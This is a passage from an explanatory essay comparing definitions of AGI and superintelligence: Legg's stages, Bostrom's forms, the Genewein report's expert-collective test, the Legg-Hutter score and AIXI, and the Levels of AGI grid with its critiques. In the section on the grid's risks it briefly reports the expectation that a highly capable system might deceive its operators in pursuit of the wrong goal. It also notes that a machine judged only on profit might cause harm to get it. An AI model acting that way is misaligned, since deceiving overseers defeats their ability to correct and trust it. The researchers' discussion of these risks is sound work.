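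Legg said in December 2025 that it would take some years to close the remaining gaps in typical abilities, and that in the meantime systems would reach professional level "and beyond", perhaps in coding and mathematics. He still guessed that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. The interval could be much shorter if the last missing ability turned out to be a typical one, such as continual learning, because a system might already have many exceptional abilities when it became a minimal AGI.

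Both stages may depend on the same missing ability. Shalyt and colleagues point out that Einstein "chewed on relativity for a decade" and think AI systems similarly need to be able to hold on to an unpopular idea for years while evidence accumulates. A system that cannot build on what it worked out last month will struggle with both a new theory and a new job.

Full AGI must require more than continual learning, though, since almost everyone can learn continually and almost nobody discovers anything like relativity. Hassabis said at the Indian Institute of Science that the hardest thing for machines to imitate is probably scientific taste, the sense of which questions are worth asking. Shalyt and colleagues agree that judging ideas is harder than producing them, and add that great scientists rarely write down how they judge ideas, so AI systems have little to learn from. If taste is separate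 from continual learning, full AGI could still be many years away when minimal AGI arrives. But Hassabis also thinks that people acquire taste by doing research and not just by studying it. In that case a machine would need to learn from its own experience before it could develop taste, and progress on continual learning would bring both stages closer.

### Proving a conjecture and framing a theory

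Hassabis does not think the mathematical results bring AI near his standard. At Davos he said that coming up with a breakthrough conjecture is much harder than solving one, and that today's systems are nowhere near true invention, however many of Erdős's problems they solve.

Shalyt and colleagues make a similar distinction for physics. They sort discoveries into new solutions, such as a prediction of how a protein folds; new laws, such as Kepler's laws of planetary motion; and new frameworks, such as calculus. AI systems have contributed solutions and laws, but as of July 2026 Shalyt and colleagues could not name a framework that came from an AI. They do not attribute this to a lack of creativity, and cite the disproof of Erdős's conjecture as evidence that AI can make unexpected choices. They think AI systems are good at checking a hypothesis against data and increasingly good at working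 out its consequences. Einstein instead developed general relativity by starting with abstract principles and finding a theory that satisfied them. He looked for evidence only afterwards, rather than fitting the theory to measurements of Mercury's orbit.

They admit that the categories are rough. Karl Schwarzschild's solution of Einstein's equations was technically just a solution, but it revealed black holes and changed how physicists understood the theory. A proof can also introduce a method that other mathematicians turn into a new subject. The distinction is still good enough to show that disproving conjectures does not amount to full AGI. But it doesn't restore the expected order of the stages, because disproving an open conjecture is already far beyond what people can typically do.

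Part of the difference may be how quickly people can check the work. Mathematicians can often confirm a counterexample soon after they see it. A new physical theory takes longer. Einstein completed general relativity in 1915, but astronomers did not observe starlight bending as it predicts until 1919. Shalyt and colleagues also note that revolutionary work looks wrong to specialists until they change their minds. If a machine proposed such a theory today, physicists might take it for a mistake, and might not know for years that the machine had done what Einstein did.

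## Artificial superintelligence and where it begins

Legg said in the Google DeepMind interview that "every definition I've ever come up with" for artificial superintelligence (ASI) "has some sort of significant problems." He described it only vaguely, as a system with the generality of an AGI and abilities far beyond what humans can reach. He didn't say what the problems were, but the published definitions have many. They differ most on which humans the system has to outperform, and the two that Legg co-wrote set different thresholds.

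### Faster, larger or better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". As El Louadi and Ben Romdhane note, these domains include scientific creativity, social skills and general wisdom, so a chess program doesn't count. The definition leaves open whether "humans" means typical people, the best people or people working together.

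The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence, which include speed and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do a year of human thinking in about 32 seconds, and the outside world would seem very slow. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, though it may be no faster or better at the work they can do.

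Speed and quality are different. With enough time and paper, a person could carry out any computer program by hand, including one that produced a much better mind, but this does not show that people lack only time. The person would not need to understand the instructions, and someone would first have to write the program, which running an ordinary mind faster does not supply.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Leo and Pablo, in *Collective superintelligence*, give Bostrom's condition that its overall performance, across many very general domains, "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". If the comparison were with a single engineer instead, an aircraft manufacturer might count as a superintelligence, because it can already do things that none of its engineers could do alone.

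The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence doubts that individual and collective intelligence can be fully separated. He suggests in *machine learning futures 6* (2016) that people became individually intelligent because they needed to model one another to plan together. People also rely on one another's knowledge. A mathematician working alone still uses theorems that others proved, so a machine that competes with her is already competing with a group.

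### Better than every human

In their Levels of AGI scheme, Morris and colleagues call a system "Superhuman" if it outperforms 100 per cent of humans. They define an ASI as a general system at this level, which can do a wide range of tasks better than anyone alive. A machine only slightly better than the best person at each task would qualify, so their ASI begins at the top of the human range, much like Chalmers's AI+, whereas Legg's begins far beyond it.

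They also expect that an ASI might do things no human can do, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals. Such abilities would be strange evidence for superintelligence, because a system needs very little skill to outperform humans at something no human can do. For example, a program that correctly interpreted one whale call in ten might count as superintelligent by this standard.

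People can already do some tasks as well as possible. For example, two careful players of noughts and crosses always draw, so no machine can outperform them. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, allows for this by requiring a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that nothing could do better. Optimality is harder to judge in writing novels or running a city than in noughts and crosses, where anyone can check what perfect play is. Legg also wonders whether computational complexity might prevent a superintelligence from being much better than people at some things.

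A bigger problem is that people do much of their most difficult work in groups. Nobody can design a modern airliner alone, so a machine that produced a workable but mediocre design would outperform every individual human. But no airline would prefer that design to what manufacturers already sell. "Better than 100 per cent of humans" is therefore a low standard for airliner design, although it is a high one for chess.

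### Tens of thousands of experts and ten years

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg co-wrote, uses "AGI" for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. It defines an ASI as a system that exceeds large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A collective's performance is the best that a large, well-coordinated group could achieve, whether through its best member or through a team of the ideal size. In chess, the group could let its strongest player choose the moves, while for an airliner it could use thousands of engineers. The standard is therefore never lower than that of the best individual, and it is much higher for large projects.

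The definition compares AI with groups of people partly because one AI may run as millions of instances at once, as today's language models do. It is hard to say whether those instances are one mind or a million, but a machine that outperforms whole organisations counts as an ASI either way.

Genewein and colleagues make the standard more concrete with a hypothetical contest. The machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. They compare such groups to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A group of 20,000 would put in 200,000 years of work. A stricter contest could also require speed, for example by giving the machine one year to produce something better than the experts could in ten.

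The experts are limited to 2010 technology because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, the experts could in principle match any ASI by building one themselves and having it solve the problem, so no machine could ever count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues consider ten years with 2010 technology too little to build an ASI.

The experts may only need to build narrower AI, however. DeepMind published the full method behind AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, in 2021, eleven years after the 2010 cut-off. Tens of thousands of specialists starting at the cut-off might have built something similar within ten years, although the computer chips of 2010 would have held them back. The contest therefore gets harder for the machine the more the experts are allowed to invent.

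Another way to deal with improving tools would be to define ASI by human obsolescence, the point at which people, whatever tools they have, can no longer add anything useful to what machines do. This definition needs no date, but it would measure other things besides intelligence. A country might require human judges long after machines gave better judgments, so people would still be needed. A cheap machine could also replace people at many jobs without being better at them.

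Nobody can hold the contest with the 2010 experts, because it would require tens of thousands of people to forget everything discovered since then. Judges would have to estimate what the group would have achieved. Genewein and colleagues offer the comparison as an informal description and say that precise thresholds matter less than a large gap between AGI and ASI. The description is precise enough for discussing how AGI might lead to ASI, but not for deciding whether a particular machine has just become ASI.

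### Three difficult cases

The definitions agree on how to classify systems that excel at one thing, but not on how to classify systems that are good at everything or exist in great numbers.

| System | Bostrom's 2014 definition | Better than every human | Better than expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No, because it is narrow | No, because it is narrow |
| An AI at expert level in everything | Depends on which humans | No | No, but well above AGI |
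| A million copies of a median-level AGI | Only if they far outperform existing groups | Depends on whether the copies count as one system | Only if they outperform the experts |

AlphaFold fails every definition because it has almost no generality. Morris and colleagues still put it at their highest level for narrow systems, since it predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence better than the world's top scientists. Whether it would outperform a large group of experts depends on the size of the job. Thousands of experts with the laboratories of 2010 could often measure one protein's structure with X-rays, perhaps more accurately than AlphaFold predicts it, but they couldn't do this for every known protein in ten years.

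Suppose an AI is at expert level in every field. If "expert" means the 90th percentile of skilled adults, as it does for Morris and colleagues, about one in ten chemists would still be better at chemistry, and one in ten lawyers better at law. The AI would greatly exceed a typical person in almost every field but would not exceed the best person in any, so it is unclear whether it would meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, in the wide gap between their AGI and their ASI.

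The million copies are the hardest case. In ten years they would do ten million years of work, fifty times as much as the 20,000 experts. They would probably beat the experts easily at translating every book in a national library, but if they can't follow the mathematics in a difficult proof, a million copies may get no further than one. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that running more instances of a system does not make the individual model more intelligent, but that an organisation of many instances might be much more intelligent than any one of them.

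How much the copies gain from working together depends on whether they make different mistakes. Suppose each has a 55 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. A majority vote of 1,001 copies will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but only 55 per cent of the time if they all make the same errors. Copies of one system have the same training, so they are likely to share many blind spots. Giving them different experience would help, but copies that became experts in different fields would no longer be a million median-level AGIs.

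### A score without people

All these definitions use human performance as the measure, so they change with the people and tools in the comparison. The Legg-Hutter score, mentioned earlier as the neutral standard from which Legg turned back to human ability, does not involve people at all. Legg and Hutter set it out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), after reviewing many definitions by psychologists and others. They concluded that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned this into a formula:

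$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could produce and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. The symbol $\sum$ means that the terms for all of them are added together.
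- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they consider it intelligent to prefer simple explanations. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 next, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test.

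Suppose there were only two environments, a coin game and chess. In the coin game, which comes from *Universal Intelligence*, the player earns a reward for correctly guessing how many heads two tossed coins will show. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time, while choosing at random among zero, one and two wins a third of the time. Suppose also that the program for the coin game is 3 bits long and the program for chess is 5, though real ones would be much longer. The two agents to compare are a chess program that guesses at random in the coin game and a general learner that plays chess badly.

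| Environment | Weight | Chess program's value | Value × weight | Learner's value | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin game (3 bits) | 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.042 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Chess (5 bits) | 1/32 | 0.90 | 0.028 | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| Score | | | 0.070 | | 0.072 |

The learner wins narrowly because the coin game counts four times as much as chess. On a reference machine that described chess in 3 bits and the coin game in 5, the chess program would win by 0.123 to 0.053. Bill Hibbard's book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the extreme version of this problem. For any environment, there is a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on its performance there. Legg and Hutter suggested limiting the choice of reference machine, for example to the one with the fewest internal states.

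The weights cause more trouble at the superhuman end of the scale. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that they give the simplest problems a great deal of influence on the score. An environment whose shortest program is 30 bits longer than another's gets about a billionth of the weight. Running a hospital takes far more than 30 bits to describe, so a machine could be vastly better at it than people and barely improve its score. Genewein and colleagues use the score as a guide to what wider and wider sets of tasks would measure, not as a literal test. They also mention that it could be restricted to tasks of current and future human interest, which would make the definition depend on human interests again.

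### AIXI, the top of the scale

Hutter's agent AIXI achieves the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a possible description of the world, and gives simpler ones a higher probability. After each observation, it updates these probabilities, calculates the expected reward of each possible course of action across all the environments, and takes the first step of the best one. If the coins in the guessing game nearly always came up heads, AIXI would soon guess two.

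AIXI explores without needing a separate instruction to do so. At first it is very uncertain about the world, and an action that reduces this uncertainty can be worth taking for the reward it makes possible later. It stops experimenting once it knows enough.

AIXI has the highest score on average over all environments, but an agent made for one environment can beat it there. *Universal Intelligence* describes a game in which a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and nothing for saying no, except that at the thirteenth note the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. An intelligent player will have learned to say yes by then, while a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

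Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Programs can approximate it, and Genewein and colleagues say that some are guaranteed to improve with more computing power. But the resources that the brute-force versions need grow very rapidly with each equal gain in intelligence. AIXI also can't model itself as part of the world, because it considers only environments that a computer could produce, and it is not itself computable. Researchers have recently extended the theory to deal with this.

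Legg and Hutter's *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) puts simple adaptive agents and AIXI on the same scale. People and ASI would fall somewhere between them, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, states that the measure is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly. AIXI therefore shows that the scale extends to an ideal no machine can reach, but not how far the machines people could build might surpass human intelligence.

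### A brain and a data centre

Legg's argument that there is a lot of room is about hardware. In the Google DeepMind interview he compared a human brain with a large data centre:

| Property | Brain | Data centre | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 watts | 200 megawatts | 10 million |
| Weight | A few pounds | Several million pounds | 1 million |
| Signal frequency | 100 to 200 hertz | 10 billion hertz | 50 to 100 million |
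| Signal speed | 30 metres per second | 300,000 kilometres per second | 10 million |

He put the advantage at "six, seven, maybe eight orders of magnitude" (factors of ten) on all four measures at once. His arithmetic is right. The ratios are seven orders of magnitude for power, six for weight, nearly eight for frequency and seven for speed. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, but that hardly affects the comparison.

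Legg concluded that human intelligence is "absolutely not" the upper limit. He compared thinking with other abilities in which machines have overtaken people: people can't outrun a dragster, lift more than a crane or see further than the Hubble telescope. The argument is strong against the view that no physical object could be more intelligent than the human brain. Evolution had to make a brain that a person could carry and feed, but a data centre doesn't have those limits.

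The four ratios can't simply be multiplied, though, and some of them offset each other. A signal travelling at 30 metres per second crosses 15 centimetres of brain in about 5 milliseconds. A signal travelling at the speed of light crosses a 300-metre data centre in about a millionth of a second. The second signal travels 10 million times faster, but its crossing is only about 5,000 times quicker because it has 2,000 times as far to go.

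Power is also a poor measure of thinking. If a computer needed 1,000 times as much energy as a brain for the same mental work, the data centre would have the capacity of 10,000 brains, not 10 million. And if its owners ran a million copies of an AI on it, each would have only 200 watts. The result might be a very large workforce in which no single mind is better than a human one.

More computing power doesn't automatically make a system more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress has come from searching more efficiently. Legg accepts that going far beyond human intelligence depends on a better understanding of how to build intelligent systems. Fast communication could even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues cite Lawrence's argument that people form deep models of the world because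 they can take in and pass on so little information, and that machines without this limit may never need to. Training on human writing seems to give machines some of our abstractions, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

Some limits on progress would remain even with a better mind. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, an essay that predates his book, called human brain power arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. Where that is true, a superintelligence could speed up development enormously. But Genewein and colleagues list other limits, including the time needed to build things and to run experiments that no computer can simulate accurately. If a superintelligence designed a drug to prevent dementia but could not simulate its effects on a human body, it might still have to wait twenty years to find out whether the drug worked.

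## The Levels of AGI grid of performance and generality

The definition of ASI as a general system that outperforms every human is part of Levels of AGI, a grid that rates AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. Morris and colleagues proposed the grid in 2023 and published it in the proceedings of the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The latest version, from September 2025, renames the second-highest level from "Virtuoso" to "Exceptional", which they think describes it better. It keeps the examples from 2023, so its ratings of chatbots are now a historical record.

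### Six principles from nine definitions

Before building the grid, Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier accounts of AGI or similar concepts, including those of Gubrud, Legg, Marcus and OpenAI, and drew from them six principles that they think any definition should follow.

1. Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a person exchanges text with a hidden partner and has to decide whether it is a human or a machine. Morris and colleagues object that this often shows how easy people are to fool, and that language models already pass some versions of it. But they agree with Turing that it is easier to measure what a machine can do than whether it thinks. They reject Searle's "strong AI" as a criterion because scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine. They also drop Gubrud's comparison with the brain, since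 language models work well without learning as people do.

2. Require both generality and performance. This is the principle behind their reply to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig, who counted the chatbots of 2023 as AGI because of their range. Marcus's definition asks for reliability as well as flexibility, so it covers both.

3. Require cognitive and metacognitive abilities, but not physical ones. Most of the nine definitions concern non-physical tasks, and robots lag behind other AI systems. A machine might turn out to need a body to learn some things about the world, but the body would then be one way of reaching AGI and not part of what AGI means. Learning is different. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan defined AGI as AI that can learn as broad a range of tasks as a human, and Morris and colleagues agree that learning is essential, because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for every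 use.

4. Look at potential, not deployment. OpenAI's definition, based on economically valuable work, offers a possible yardstick, but a system can be capable of such work and never do it. If a country allowed only human lawyers to draw up wills, a machine that did it perfectly would have no effect on the legal profession. Morris and colleagues would still give it credit for the ability.

5. Test tasks that people value in real life, a property that researchers call ecological validity. The challenge of turning $100,000 into $1 million comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Morris and colleagues like the fact that it is a complicated task in the real world, but warn that a machine judged only on profit might do harm to get it. They would accept tests that are hard to score automatically if those tests capture skills people care about.

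6. Describe the path to AGI, not a single endpoint. Their model is the set of levels for driving automation, which lets people discuss a partly automated car without first agreeing on what a self-driving car is. Different definitions of AGI can then refer to different levels.

### Two columns and six rows

The grid has a column for narrow systems, which do a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and another for general systems, which do a wide range of non-physical tasks and can learn new skills. The rows give the level of performance, which from Competent upwards is measured against adults who have the relevant skill.

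| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not applicable | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from around 1970 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
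| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (formerly Virtuoso) | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess program Stockfish | None (this would be ASI) |

Morris and colleagues call these placements approximate because there is not yet an agreed standard set of tasks for deciding them. They don't explain why Deep Blue and AlphaGo, which both won matches against champions, rank below Stockfish. It may be because each lost a game in its match, whereas no human now has a realistic chance against Stockfish.

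A general system's level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it can perform much better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading chatbots to be Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. Their overall level was therefore Emerging AGI. Morris and colleagues suggested that developers publish each model's mix of levels along with the model.

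The name "Emerging AGI" is unfortunate, because it applies the term AGI to systems that most researchers would not have called AGI. Legg and his colleagues wrote that Competent AGI was the level closest to most earlier ideas of AGI, and that no public system had reached it. Somebody who read only the label "Emerging AGI" could conclude that they thought AGI had arrived in 2023.

DALL-E 2 illustrates a conflict between two of the principles. Morris and colleagues rate it Expert for the quality of its pictures, but say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write prompts good enough to get its best work. As evidence, they cite user studies and a website where people buy and sell prompts. The Expert rating is based on the system's potential, but ecological validity seems to require testing what happens when ordinary people use it, which would make it Competent.

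The levels are meant to connect stages of progress with particular risks. Morris and colleagues expect Expert AGI to cause job losses and economic disruption, although it would make fewer mistakes than systems at lower levels. They think the worst risks are most likely at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of the wrong goal. They rate autonomy on a separate scale, because a developer could keep even a very capable system under close human control.

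*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) uses the grid to limit its safety plan to systems up to Exceptional AGI, leaving new risks from superintelligence for later work. A developer who follows the plan therefore has to know when a system has gone beyond Exceptional, which requires exact boundaries between the levels.

### How many tasks are "most"?

The boundaries are not exact, because Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or how many of them a system must do at a given level. Suppose that testers agree on 100 tasks and get these results for one system:

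| Level reached | Number of tasks | Tasks at this level or above |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman | 3 | 3 |
| Exceptional | 9 | 12 |
| Expert | 20 | 32 |
| Competent | 40 | 72 |
| Emerging | 28 | 100 |

The system is at least Competent at 72 of the 100 tasks, so it is a Competent AGI if "most tasks" means 51 per cent. If "most" means 90 per cent, it is an Emerging AGI and would have to reach the Competent level at 18 more tasks to move up.

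The disagreement can grow as the system improves. Suppose its developers raise 19 of the 40 Competent tasks to Expert and change nothing else. The system is now at least Expert at 51 tasks, so it counts as an Expert AGI under the 51 per cent rule. Under the 90 per cent rule it is still Emerging, two levels lower, because the 28 weakest tasks have not changed.

Morris and colleagues use wording that fits both a bare majority and a 90 per cent threshold. They require a system to reach a given level on "most cognitive tasks", and say that one that passes the majority of a suitable test can be assumed to have that level for practical purposes. But they also expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. That suggests a figure closer to 90 per cent than to 51, although they mention 90 only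 as an example of the kind of rule they hesitate to set.

*Levels of AGI* also has a stricter test, in which testers can show that a system is not an AGI at a given level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Taken literally, this is close to Legg's rule that one confirmed failure disqualifies a system, and it conflicts with a pass mark below 100 per cent. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* by Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describes a level as a floor of general ability, with the system's strengths as spikes above it. If the floor is simply the lowest score, the invented system is Emerging despite its 72 better results. If a few scores can fall below the floor, someone still has to decide how many.

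Even if testers agreed on a percentage, the result would still depend on how they divided up the tasks. Suppose that 50 of the 72 stronger tasks are writing tasks, such as composing a letter of complaint, a wedding speech or a product description. Another group of testers might use only 5 writing tasks. If the system is at least Competent at all 5, it now reaches that level on 27 tasks out of 55, or 49 per cent, so the same system fails even the 51 per cent rule.

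Testers could also make some tasks compulsory. Morris and colleagues leave open whether a system should have to pass metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill, whatever its other results. But their third principle already makes these abilities a requirement for generality. Under that principle, the system isn't a Competent AGI if learning is among its 28 weak tasks, even if "most" means 51 per cent.

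They left all this open partly because they thought that choosing the tasks was too complicated for one group of researchers and should involve several organisations and disciplines. They also wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers could keep adding tasks, since nobody can list everything that a general intelligence might do. Adding tasks would make it harder for developers to train a system only for the test, but it could also change a system's level without any change in the system. For example, a Competent AGI could be reclassified as an Emerging AGI if testers added 30 tasks that it couldn't do.

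### A typical person and a median programmer

Morris and colleagues say that Competent AGI is probably the best match for Legg's definition of what he now calls minimal AGI. Both seem to describe a machine of ordinary human ability, but Legg's standard is what people can typically do, while a Competent system has to do at least as well as the median adult who already has the skill.

The difference is small for an ability nearly everyone has, such as following a conversation, but very large for programming. Suppose 30 out of 1,000 adults can program. A system that matches the median programmer counts as Competent on the grid, and it programs better than about 985 of the 1,000 adults, because it outperforms about 15 of the programmers and all 970 of the others. Under Legg's definition, programming would not be on the list, because people can't typically do it. At most, the system would have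 to learn as much programming as a typical adult could from a course, and most people who finish a first course are far from the level of the median programmer.

For a task such as programming, it makes sense to compare AI systems with skilled adults. The median adult can't program, so a machine could beat that person with one short program that worked. Morris and colleagues accept either ordinary adults or experts as the comparison, and point out that experts are particularly useful for practical skills that affect safety or the economy. For example, a company worried about cyberattacks wants to know how an AI compares with good programmers rather than with the public.

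The choice also changes what the scheme measures. *A Definition of AGI* aims to measure only core mental abilities, so it separates human-level AI from "economy-level AI" and leaves out specialised know-how with economic value. *Levels of AGI* includes such know-how whenever a specialised task is on the list. A Competent AGI might then have to match the median accountant at accounting, the median nurse at planning a patient's care and the median translator at translation. Despite the modest name, a system that reached this level over a long list of professional tasks would have a wider range of skills than any human being.

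It is also unclear who counts as skilled. For English writing, Morris and colleagues require only literacy and fluency, which is not a very demanding standard. A similar standard for programming might include anyone who has written a working program. If 150 of 1,000 adults meet it, a system at the 50th percentile of skilled adults is better than about 925 of the 1,000. If only 30 professionals count as skilled, a system at the same percentile has to be better than about 985.

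The Emerging level covers everything between an unskilled person and that median. A system that can barely write a working program is Emerging at programming, and so is one that is better than 40 per cent of professional programmers, even though many companies would find only the second useful.

Morris and colleagues do not always follow their own rule of comparing systems with skilled adults. They justify DALL-E 2's Expert rating by saying that its pictures are better than most people can draw. That shows only that it beats the general public, but an Expert rating should mean that it beats nine out of ten people who can draw. They also use Legg's comparison instead of their own when they say that testers should look for tasks that "people can typically do".

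Competent AGI is harder to reach than minimal AGI in that the system must match skilled people at tasks most adults have never learned. But it only has to do so for most tasks, whereas Legg allows no persistent gaps in what people typically do. A system that matched median professionals at law, medicine and programming but could never count the lines in a diagram might be a Competent AGI but would not be a minimal AGI. A system with all the abilities of a sensible adult who had left school at sixteen could be a minimal AGI but would remain at Emerging if the list of tasks included many professional ones.

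### No row for full AGI

The grid has no level for full AGI. Exceptional AGI falls short because it requires only 99th-percentile performance. In a world with 100,000 physicists, a system at that level could be worse at physics than 1,000 of them. Hardly any of those 1,000 will produce a theory as important as general relativity, so a system could reach Exceptional without being capable of work like Einstein's.

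The Superhuman level is slightly too high to mark full AGI. A system that exactly equalled the best person in every field would be a full AGI on the strictest reading, but it would not be Superhuman because it would not outperform those people. It would fall in the Exceptional row, along with the system that 1,000 physicists could beat, so the grid does not capture Legg's distinction between very good and historically great work.

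On a more lenient reading, a full AGI needs to match only one great mind. A system that equaled Einstein in physics and the median skilled adult in everything else would be a Competent AGI, because a level depends on performance at most tasks. If developers could train one copy of a design to be a great physicist and another to be a great composer, each copy could also be Competent overall, and its level would not show that the design could produce both.

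Adding a row for the 99.99th percentile would not solve this, because testers would have trouble measuring it. If they gave a physics test to 1,000 randomly chosen physicists, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance that the group included anyone in the top 0.01 per cent. Burnell and colleagues face a similar difficulty. They say that even a score in the 99th percentile for all ten of their faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely to contain the full range of human ability. A stronger test would require a system to equal the best person in the sample, but they point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Replacing one exceptional participant with another could change the standard considerably.

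For the same reason, a scheme based on testing samples of people seems unlikely to identify full AGI. General relativity was a one-time discovery, so there are no scores from other physicists to compare it with. A test like Hassabis's proposed relativity test suits this stage better, despite its problems with leaked knowledge.

Legg's remaining stage, ASI, has a closer counterpart in the Superhuman row, although that row starts lower.

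### Objections to the levels

Some critics think that two columns are too few. A hospital assistant that reads scans, writes to patients and plans the rota does more than one clearly defined task, but it is not general if it can do nothing outside medicine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they criticise Morris and colleagues for making it a choice between narrow and general, and propose five grades based on the breadth of tasks an agent has mastered. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) makes a smaller change by adding a "Broad" column between the original two, for systems that do varied and complex tasks in several domains. The critics are right about the grid, but Morris and colleagues already define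 generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. That range can be wider or narrower, so they could add columns without changing anything else.

A more serious objection is that an overall level hides the weaknesses that matter most. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a system that exceeds human performance in 80 per cent of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20 per cent. A system that is weak in poetry and music could still do most office jobs, but one that is weak in learning and planning may be unable to finish any long piece of work. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that there will be no clear point at which AGI is reached, because AI systems will not gain all the relevant abilities at the same time. It advises governments to watch for specific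 dangerous abilities, such as expert-level virology, instead of waiting for a general threshold.

Morris and colleagues accept much of this. They never wanted a single threshold, and they warned in 2023 that the order in which a system acquires skills could affect safety, for example if it became good at chemical engineering before ethical reasoning. By 2026, Morris, Altman and colleagues were recommending that developers track both the floor and the spikes. They argue that the floor still matters because a complicated attack rarely depends on one skill. A system that knows a great deal of virology but cannot plan is less dangerous than one that can also plan. But they concede that a system with the right strengths could transform society long before its floor reached the level of AGI. A government that tracked only the floor could therefore be taken by surprise, and the advice in *Superintelligence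 Strategy* seems sound for any ability that is dangerous largely on its own.

Percentiles of human performance are also a less reliable measure of machines than of people. A person who scores in the 90th percentile on a law exam is probably good at related legal work that the exam did not cover. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* explains that the same inference fails for AI systems, which can do very well on one problem and badly on a similar one. Its example is a sum about a man who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are smaller than average. The size of the five does not affect the total, which is 190. In 2025, researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse when sums included such irrelevant details. A model could therefore be in a high percentile for the original sums and a much lower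 one for sums that most people would consider equally easy.

Morris and colleagues' best answer is to insist on realistic, open-ended tasks and a test that keeps growing. More varied tasks would make testers more likely to notice this kind of failure. But testers could still infer less from an AI system's percentile than from a person's about performance on the tasks they had left out.

Human performance also changes when people get better tools. If most programmers start to use AI assistants, the median programmer will produce better work, and a system that used to be Competent at programming may drop to Emerging without getting any worse. Morris and colleagues leave open whether people should have such tools in the comparison, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. They would compare a self-driving car with a person driving a car that has modern safety aids, since that is what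 it would replace. Comparing systems with people who use current tools is sensible for deciding whether to use a system, but less useful for tracking progress over many years, because the same level could mean different things in 2023 and 2033. Testers could solve that by giving the year of the human results along with the level.

Percentiles also show who is better but not by how much. Two chess programs that beat every human are both Superhuman, even if one always beats the other. Morris, Altman and colleagues propose measuring a system's distance from the human average in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. This gives more detail but brings back the difficulty Chalmers had with distances between scores. A percentile needs only a ranking, which is a considerable advantage for a scheme that has to cover writing, mathematics and conversation, since these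 have no common unit.

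## Stages measured by cognitive ability

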